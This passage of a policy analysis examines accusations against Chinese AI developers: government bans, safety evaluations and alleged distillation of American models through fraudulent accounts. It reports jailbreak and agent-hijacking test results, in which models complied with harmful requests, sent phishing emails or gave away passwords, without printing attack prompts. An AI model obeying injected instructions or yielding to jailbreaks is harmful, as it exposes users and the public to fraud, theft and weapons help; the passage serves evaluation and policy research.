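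In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February while it worked with the privacy regulator (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025). In April, the regulator found that the company had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent (Lee and Yim, *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*, 2025). DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and let users refuse the transfers. Downloads resumed on April 28, after the company followed at least some of the regulator's recommendations (Reuters, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*, 2025).

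#### Bans on government use

Other restrictions concerned national security and covered only official use. On January 31, Taiwan's digital ministry told government departments not to use DeepSeek, giving as its first reason that the service "is a Chinese product" (Taipei Times, 2025). Three days later, the premier turned this advice into a formal ban, citing censorship and the risk to data, according to Pakistan Today's *Taiwan bans government use of DeepSeek AI over security risks* (2025).

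Taiwanese officials were already forbidden to give confidential information to any generative AI system, including American ones, according to the ministry's *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. The document based the DeepSeek ban on 2019 rules about products that endanger national cybersecurity. Those rules also cover public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure. DeepSeek therefore faced an additional restriction because of its origin.

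Australia ordered its agencies on February 4 to remove DeepSeek from government systems. The head of the Home Affairs department cited the amount of data DeepSeek collected and the possibility that a foreign government could demand that data in ways that conflict with Australian law, Information Age reported. The order did not cover government-owned corporations such as Australia Post, and the government allowed exemptions. South Korea also blocked DeepSeek on government devices, according to Fortune (2025). The governor of Texas banned DeepSeek and related apps from state devices, citing data collection and Communist Party infiltration of critical infrastructure, according to the OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025).

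Under the 1998 definition, these bans are weak examples of securitization. Governments routinely decide what software runs on their own computers, Taiwan and Australia acted under existing rules, and neither ban stopped private citizens from using DeepSeek. Australia made such exclusions even more routine in October 2025, when it introduced a general technology standard with a list of forbidden products, according to Cyber Daily. The bans fit Balzacq's definition better, because officials made a specific policy against a threat they associated with China.

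### Four tests of selectivity

An accusation is selective if critics judge similar conduct differently depending on who is responsible, but a selective accusation can still be true. If police stop one speeding driver and ignore others, that driver has a fair complaint but was still speeding. The theories suggest four ways to look for selectivity, each of which can also produce evidence against it.

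| Test | Evidence of selectivity | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same conduct, different label | Critics call one company reckless and excuse another for the same act | Critics describe both in the same terms |
| Same conduct, different penalty | One company suffers more for equal harm and equal cooperation | Penalties match, or harm and cooperation explain the gap |
| Standards drawn from what leaders already do | The rule describes leaders' habits and rejects equally safe alternatives | The rule reduces harm and leaders also have to change |
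| No way for the accused to clear its name | The label remains after the company fixes the fault | Critics say what would satisfy them and drop the charge when it happens |

#### Same conduct, different label

This test comes from Gusterson's method of applying a critic's reasons to the critic's own side. An essay published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation gives the example that an American president can condemn North Korea for testing a missile in the same week that the United States tests one, and nobody calls it a double standard.

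Identical conduct is hard to find among AI developers, because equally weak safeguards matter more on a more capable model. A closer match is the absence of human trials of biological risk, which the Future of Life Institute found at both Western and Chinese developers. Calling only DeepSeek and Zhipu irresponsible for that omission would be selective, but criticizing DeepSeek for publishing no test results at all would not be, provided that the Western companies had published some.

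#### Same conduct, different penalty

Stigma involves discrimination as well as words, so penalties should be compared separately. Australia's list of security orders, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, at first appears to show unequal treatment. The government banned TikTok from official devices in 2023, and in February 2025 it ordered agencies to remove software made by DeepSeek and the Russian company Kaspersky. In 2026, it responded to security flaws in networking systems from the American company Cisco by telling agencies to install updates.

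But these were different problems, because Cisco can fix a flaw in its product with an update, while DeepSeek would still be subject to Chinese law after any update. An American cloud service would be a fairer comparison, since American law can also compel companies to hand over data. If Australia accepts that risk because the United States is an ally with independent courts, its decision is based on loyalty and the rule of law, and is little evidence of how carefully either company behaves.

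Italy provides a closer comparison, because the regulator that acted against a Chinese company also restricted OpenAI's processing of Italians' data in March 2023. ChatGPT returned about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. This similar treatment is evidence against the claim that Chinese companies are singled out, at least on privacy in Italy.

#### Standards drawn from what leaders already do

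The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a rule can preserve an existing order, because it let countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them and asked others not to acquire them. An AI rule requiring developers to monitor every user could work the same way. Companies with closed models could comply through their existing services, but developers who had published weights for people to run privately could not.

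A standard that a leading company met first can still be fair, since that company may have found the best way to prevent harm. It is better judged by whether it addresses a real danger, allows other methods that work equally well, and also demands something of the leaders. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty made such a demand on paper, by committing the five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Zarakol's work suggests that who writes the standard also matters, because companies may resist a sound rule if they see it as their competitors' invention.

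#### No way for the accused to clear its name

Goffman's distinction between attributes and behaviour matters most in comparing governments' objections to DeepSeek. South Korea's privacy regulator objected to DeepSeek's behaviour, told the company what to change and did not prevent its return once it had made at least some of the changes, which is evidence against selectivity. Taiwan objected to an attribute, DeepSeek's being Chinese, which the company cannot change by testing its models or protecting data more carefully.

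Taiwan's objection may still be justified, but as a judgement on the jurisdiction and not on the developer.

DeepSeek has now published a risk policy, after critics complained that it had none. They could reasonably object to the policy's lack of fixed limits, provided that they hold American companies' policies to the same requirement. If they keep saying that DeepSeek has no policy, or switch to a new complaint each time the company answers the last, their objection was probably never about the policy.

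## How well Chinese open-weight models resist misuse in tests

Weak safeguards are the easiest complaint about Chinese developers to check, because anyone can send a model harmful requests and count the refusals. In most of the main tests since 2025, Chinese open-weight models complied with harmful requests more often than the leading American closed models. The gap was very large for DeepSeek and smaller for some other companies, and part of it comes from how testers set up the comparison.

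### Cisco's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known early figure comes from a test of R1 that Cisco published with the University of Pennsylvania on January 31, 2025. The researchers drew 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and ran a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks. The program succeeded on all 50 prompts. The assessment cost less than $50. Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's chatbot "apparently has big holes in its security safeguards".

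R1 was the only one of six models to fail every time, as SecurityWeek noted, but two American models came close. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 failed on 96% of the prompts, according to Futurism. There were only 50 prompts, so it failed on two fewer than R1. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o failed on 86%, which CSIS misread as its success rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 36% and OpenAI's o1 on 26%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. The test is good evidence that both R1 and some popular American models were easy to jailbreak.

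Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened R1's safeguards. It did not test this explanation, and the result for Llama, on which Meta spent far more, counts against it. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it sells AI Defense, a product that uses a similar testing method, and its article advised companies to buy third-party protection.

### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

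On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a much larger evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

In the hijacking tests, CAISI ran the models as agents in a simulated environment that contained malicious instructions. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. CAISI's summary reported the ratio without the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean rates of 60% and 5%, which would make DeepSeek's agents unusable for sensitive work, or 6% and 0.5%, which might be tolerable for some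 tasks.

With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gave slightly different figures for detailed answers to such requests, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones. R1-0528 also refused only four of Anthropic's 24 questions about biological weapons, so two testers using different questions reached similar conclusions about it.

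#### State narratives

CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported this finding alongside the security results.

The language of the question greatly affects how often a model agrees with Party talking points. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On average, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

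CAISI announced these results together with the security findings, but they are relevant to the charge of censorship. They do not measure misuse, because a model that repeats no propaganda could still write malware on request.

#### Hartford's objections

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes models that don't refuse requests, including Dolphin, so he has reason to play down a test that scores models higher for refusing, but some of his objections are sound.

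He is right that the evaluation contains no evidence of spyware or hidden code in DeepSeek's weights, and that a downloaded copy avoids the privacy risk of DeepSeek's app. But attackers can hijack a local copy too. If an agent on a company's own server obeys a malicious email asking for passwords, the attacker gets them even though DeepSeek never sees them.

Hartford also wrote that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. That is wrong, because CAISI's comparison included gpt-oss, which is an open-weight model. The comparison was still narrow, since gpt-oss was the only American open model in it and CAISI left out Llama and Mistral. Cisco's figure for Llama suggests that DeepSeek would have looked less unusual if CAISI had included older American open models.

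The private benchmarks are a real limitation because outsiders cannot repeat those tests, but keeping the questions private is meant to stop developers from training their models on the answers. Hartford's complaint that CAISI did not look for American bias is stronger. CAISI's results show which models repeat Beijing's narratives more often, but not which are politically neutral.

Finally, he objected that CAISI had not tested early American models such as GPT-3. That comparison would not have helped a company choosing a model in 2025, but it would matter more for judging blame. If American developers had released equally weak models at the same stage, DeepSeek's conduct would look like inexperience or a shortage of money. Hartford himself attributes the results to low spending on safety training, which may explain them, but a developer that could afford to build R1 could presumably have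 afforded more safety training.

### Chinese or merely open?

DeepSeek's models are both Chinese and open-weight, and either property might explain their results. Closed models already did better in safety tests before DeepSeek became famous. In *S-Eval* (2024), a set of safety tests in Chinese and English, jailbreaks in Chinese succeeded 34% of the time against OpenAI's closed GPT-4-Turbo and 46% of the time against the most robust open model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen.

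In CAISI's evaluation, gpt-oss matters because it is an American open-weight model. CAISI's summary gives only a combined jailbreaking figure of 8% for the American models. If that is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss cannot have complied with more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. TechRepublic's range would put it at 12% or below. Hartford called the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gave no figures. On CAISI's numbers, publishing the weights does not explain most of DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate. The hijacking ratio is less informative on this point because CAISI compared DeepSeek with American "frontier" models, which may not include gpt-oss.

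Reflection AI's later *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models, all of them open, on a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. The larger gpt-oss refused 61.3% and Reflection's own model, Beam, refused 64.6%. All eight Chinese models, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and three versions of DeepSeek V4, refused 35.9% or less, but so did Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

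Reflection, an American company that competes with every developer in this comparison, published the test, and its own model came second. Still, the results support the premise that a responsible developer could do better. Training an open model to refuse more dangerous requests didn't make it much less useful for ordinary biology. Beam answered 97.2% of 144 harmless questions, compared with 97.7% to 100% for the other models.

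The best comparison of models' resistance to hijacking comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The organisers asked companies to switch off their extra filters, which removed one advantage of closed services, and participants did not know which model they were attacking.

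Attackers hijacked every model at least once. They succeeded most often against a closed American model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, skipping attacks that needed images when a model could not process them. Of the attacks tried on each model, 53% worked against Alibaba's open Qwen3 VL, 51% against Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

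Open-weight models generally did worse in the competition, but Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition, and its staff helped write the paper. Participants could not see the models' names, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the result.

### Differences among Chinese companies

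Chinese researchers have criticised DeepSeek too. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's models with five others from Chinese companies. The researchers, mainly from Beihang University in Beijing and the security company 360, wrote 3,100 test questions based on a Chinese technical standard for AI services, in Chinese and English versions. They used other AI models and human reviewers to judge the answers.

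The table shows the share of unsafe answers to direct questions in Chinese, averaged over the four categories that the researchers scored.

| Model | Company | Weights | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | Closed | 3.6% |
| Hunyuan-turbo | Tencent | Closed | 3.9% |
| Moonshot-v1 | Moonshot AI | Closed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Open | 9.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | ByteDance | Closed | 18.9% |
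| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 22.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | Open | 26.6% |

Alibaba's models had both the best and the worst results, so one company's models can differ widely. R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers thought that showing these steps gave attackers more to exploit.

Jailbreaks widened the gap between companies. DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to between 95% and 100% of prompts in many categories, and R1 mostly to between 80% and 95%. Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 1.9%. A Chinese company could therefore offer a well-protected model in early 2025, weeks after R1's release. But the researchers tested Hunyuan through Tencent's service, where a filter may have blocked some of the prompts. A lower failure rate for jailbreaks than for direct questions would fit that explanation. The result is therefore better evidence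 of how well Tencent's product resists misuse than of how well an open-weight model can.

The standard behind the questions also reflects Chinese law. One category, violations of "core socialist values", covers incitement against the state as well as the promotion of terrorism and violence. A model could therefore earn a good score partly by refusing political questions that an American tester would want it to answer. This makes the ranking a poor guide to biological risk, for example. The category does not fully explain DeepSeek's poor result, because DeepSeek also did badly on discrimination and violations of people's rights.

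DeepSeek's R1 gave unsafe answers to direct questions much more often in English than in Chinese, at average rates of about 62% and 22.5%. Ying and colleagues inferred that its safety training did not carry over well between languages. An English-speaking tester and a Chinese regulator could therefore reach quite different opinions of the same model without either being biased.

The state-owned telecommunications company China Unicom also found safety deficiencies in R1 and V3 when it tested them in Chinese. Its paper, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), cited Cisco's 100% figure as a reason for the tests. In a second paper, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the company's researchers tested smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, gave them further safety training and published the results. The retrained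 models were considerably safer and reasoned about as well as before. An outside company can retrain a model in this way only if the developer has published its weights.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's earlier models in some respects. In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on agents that worked with email, calendars and documents. It chose the most effective attack for each model and task, then tested that attack on new scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

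CAISI also used software to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, so it is weak evidence of how GLM-5.2 would do in other situations.

The results on hacking depended on how openly a request stated its purpose. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised aim, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, without stating a malicious aim. Security researchers also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such work could not help them with this. But the same answers also help criminals who don't mention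 their target. UK AISI and CAISI found the same weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a user who got past a refusal did not necessarily get more help. CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

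GLM-5.2's results are a strong reason not to treat DeepSeek's as typical of Chinese developers. They are weaker evidence that Z.ai's safeguards match those of American companies, because GLM-5.2 did best against known attacks and still trailed American models on biology.

### Downloaded weights against protected services

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the closed American models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own servers without extra filters. It used the American models through their developers' services and, for the safeguard and hijacking tests, left on the filters that ordinary customers encounter. CAISI disclosed this difference and warned that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service might give different results.

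CAISI's comparison is a fair test of what each release puts within a criminal's reach, because someone planning a crime can download GLM-5.2 and run it without a filter, but can reach Claude only through a service that has one. It doesn't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic did, because Claude's results depend on both its training and its filters, while GLM-5.2's depend on its training alone.

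DeepSeek's safeguards were also weak against jailbreaks when tested through its own service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, used that service to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request but complied with 98% to 100% when jailbreaks were used. One jailbreak, shared publicly for an older DeepSeek model, still worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have blocked it on its own servers, so its failure to do so is stronger evidence of carelessness than weaknesses that come with publishing any model's weights. The study tested no American models, so it cannot show how far behind them DeepSeek was.

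Prompt-only tests also understate how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because the tests leave its trained refusals in place. CAISI therefore described its results as a lower bound. Those refusals mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to alter the model, and people who use a copy hosted by a responsible company.

Resistance to hijacking remains more useful after a model's weights are released than safeguards against misuse by users, because the person running the agent is the intended victim and has no reason to remove the protection. Better training against hijacking would therefore protect nearly everyone who downloads the weights, and a developer cannot justify omitting it by saying that users could remove it.

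An answer can also break the rules without being much help. CAISI's biology test measured whether models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether their answers were correct. Reflection AI tested usefulness more directly in a small trial. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user did much better, but Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference, and the trial doesn't show how much either model would help people with laboratory training.

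### Testers with a national mandate

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI also has to help advance American leadership in AI, and its reports on Chinese models use American models as the standard of comparison. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only one Chinese company's models, so they could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

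There is little sign that the mandate distorted the measurements themselves. Chinese researchers found DeepSeek easy to jailbreak before CAISI did, and CAISI reported GLM-5.2's good results along with its bad ones. British testers shared responsibility for the finding about Kimi K3. CAISI staff helped write the Gray Swan paper, which reported that Google's model did worst.

CAISI's mandate shows more clearly in what it chose to publicise. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post about the Gray Swan results, CAISI wrote that the models "differed sharply" in how often participants had hijacked them. It cited its earlier finding that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading American ones, but did not mention Gemini.

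## The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models

American companies and officials often link the weak safeguards of Chinese models to copying. They say Chinese developers trained on the answers of American models and so acquired their abilities without their safeguards. This argument made a dispute over terms of service part of the case that the developers are reckless. Evidence that Chinese companies used American models' answers has grown much stronger since 2025, but there is still little evidence that doing so made their models less safe.

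### From OpenAI's claim to the White House

In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, which represents big technology companies, soon warned reporters about foreign companies "bypassing U.S. safeguards", according to Gizmodo's *The Knives Are Coming Out for DeepSeek AI*.

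OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

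Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. A single request could look harmless, so Anthropic looked for similar prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same ability. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which can be used to train another model to work through problems. Others asked Claude to grade answers.

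Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other businesses. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These claims are specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them.

The US government took up the accusation two months later. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then named the same three companies that Anthropic had named, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

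On July 22, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Anthropic's head of public policy thanked him publicly and called such distillation "industrial espionage", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The Treasury secretary said sanctions were possible.

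### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The table lists the main allegations, as reported in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

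| Company | American models it allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training R1 and V3, including on reasoning and legal work |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, including Fable 5, GPT and Gemini | Improving Kimi K2 and K3 at programming and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Improving Qwen at customer service and work as an agent |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Training its M2 model |
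| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Improving Step 4 at programming and work as an agent |
| Z.ai | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies described fraudulent accounts and a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that offered access for a fraction of the official price. Some intermediaries removed data that would identify the customer. When an American company blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies advised American companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web pointed out that this would also harm wrongly suspected customers.

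The advisory names companies, models and methods, and lists warning signs that American companies can look for. Its claims about the Chinese government are much vaguer. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than government direction. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction or coordination in the document.

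The advisory is not clearly independent of Anthropic. The advisory and Anthropic both describe MiniMax redirecting its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and prompts for a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. The agencies may have confirmed these details themselves or taken them from Anthropic.

The agencies' claim about DeepSeek's costs is weaker. They called its figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But most of the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1 are newer than the original versions of both. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. Of the models on SecureWorld's list, only GPT-4 variants could have existed when DeepSeek published the original V3 in December 2024. The newer models may have helped with later versions of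 V3 and R1, but they cannot have reduced the cost of training the original V3.

Some of the best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers confirm, independently of the accusers, that the practice exists and that some researchers were open about it, but they don't confirm the claims about fraudulent accounts.

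### The replies from the companies and Beijing

None of the three companies Anthropic accused had publicly answered its allegations when TechInformed covered them. The Next Web reported that none of the six accused companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Their silence leaves the specific claims about accounts and staff unanswered, but does not prove the allegations.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied in general terms in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on July 27. It said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but did not name any.

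After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers around the world and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, accused the United States of "stigmatizing" Chinese companies while ignoring similar conduct by its own. The agencies had already acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique, and its widespread use does not answer the complaint about false accounts.

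Chinese officials were more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

### Broken terms and lost advantage

The accusation combines three complaints: that Chinese companies broke their contracts, that they took a commercial advantage from American competitors, and that copying produces unsafe models.

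The best-supported accusation is breach of contract. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission for such use. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the companies also evaded its ban on Chinese customers and hid who they were. Such conduct is dishonest, but it is less clear whether it is theft. Reuters noted that distillation is not illegal in itself, and American officials in Chengdu warned only that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft.

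Sources disagree about how much commercial advantage the companies gained. The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but did not measure the effect. It argued that this progress therefore did not show that export controls had failed. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it supports those controls and competes with the companies it accused.

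Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to judge the effect of distillation. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, thought Moonshot had not had time to build such a strong model from Fable's answers, since by his reckoning Fable had been public for only two weeks. Nathan Lambert of Ai2 argued that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which improves a model through trial and error. If copying answers were enough, he said, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. Ball's view carries weight because his employer competes with Moonshot.

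These doubts count against the claim that copying explains most of K3's ability, but they do not clear Moonshot. The company could have used Fable's answers late in K3's training, and the September advisory accused it of distilling 18 American models in all, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

### Does copying remove safeguards?

Anthropic stated that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", then wrote more cautiously that such models were "unlikely to retain" those safeguards. Its post included no tests of the accused companies' models. Kratsios went further in his April memo, writing that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

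Distillation could plausibly copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A developer that wants a better programming model will collect working code from Claude and discard refusals, so its own model may learn to program without learning when to refuse. Claude's filters run on Anthropic's servers, so they are not copied either. But a developer that trains a model on textbooks also has to add safeguards afterwards, and distillation does not prevent a company from doing so.

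Anthropic's own evidence includes a case in which distillation was probably used to add a restriction. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive answers, and thought these would help DeepSeek's models steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek could train its models to avoid subjects when it wanted to, and weak protection against dangerous requests would be due more to its priorities than to distillation.

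Safety tests only partly support the claim. DeepSeek's models did badly, which fits it, but GLM-5.2, from another of the six accused companies, refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests. GPT-4o, the American model that Moonshot allegedly distilled for Kimi K2, also did badly in Cisco's jailbreak test, so even a perfect copy of its behaviour would have been easy to jailbreak. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with distilled data and one without, give both the same safety training and compare their refusals. Anthropic did not report such a comparison.

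The claim that dangerous abilities transfer is more credible. According to Anthropic, the three companies targeted programming, reasoning and tool use, all of which are useful for hacking. Distillation could therefore help a close follower reach dangerous hacking abilities sooner, though how much it contributes is disputed. Once the weights are public, however, the origin of the training data makes little difference to the safeguards because, as Uren pointed out, people can quickly remove safeguards from open-weight models.

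Anthropic also warned that copied abilities could end up in military systems. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The finding supports the warning, but it concerns whom the Chinese systems serve, which would matter just as much to American officials if those systems had excellent safeguards.

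### The objection that American companies copied first

Critics immediately responded to OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek by saying that OpenAI had done something similar. Publishers and independent creators were already suing OpenAI for training on their copyrighted work without permission. Gizmodo called the company's complaint the "most eye-rolling criticism" of DeepSeek. After Anthropic made its accusations in 2026, Elon Musk mocked the company over its $1.5 billion settlement of claims that it had trained models on pirated books, according to TechRound.

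Defenders of the American companies can answer that collecting public web pages is different from opening thousands of accounts under false pretences. A company that signs up for Claude accepts Anthropic's terms, while a company that copies a public blog may have no agreement with its author. The alleged use of proxies and false accounts also suggests that the Chinese companies knew they were breaking the rules, which is a good reason to judge the deception more harshly than the collection of public pages.

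But the comparison also counts against the American companies in some respects. The distillers bought access, even if through resellers at a discount, while many of the authors say nobody asked their permission. Pirated books are not public web pages either, so the distinction is a weak defence of Anthropic in that case.

The hypocrisy objection concerns unequal blame and does not show that anyone is innocent. Even if OpenAI wronged authors, DeepSeek may still have broken its agreement with OpenAI. Someone who condemns only DeepSeek needs to explain why the difference between the two acts justifies condemning only one. The objection has no bearing on safety, because an accuser's treatment of authors does not affect how strong a model's safeguards are.

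A more direct comparison is with American companies that use other developers' models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This differs from the alleged conduct because the Chinese companies published those weights for others to use. Musk's company, xAI, offers a closer comparison. He has confirmed that xAI used OpenAI's models to train its own, TechRound reported, yet the September advisory lists xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies targeted. If xAI used ordinary accounts, critics can fairly judge the Chinese companies more severely for their deception, but they cannot consistently call DeepSeek reckless for training on a competitor's answers while treating the same practice as normal at xAI.

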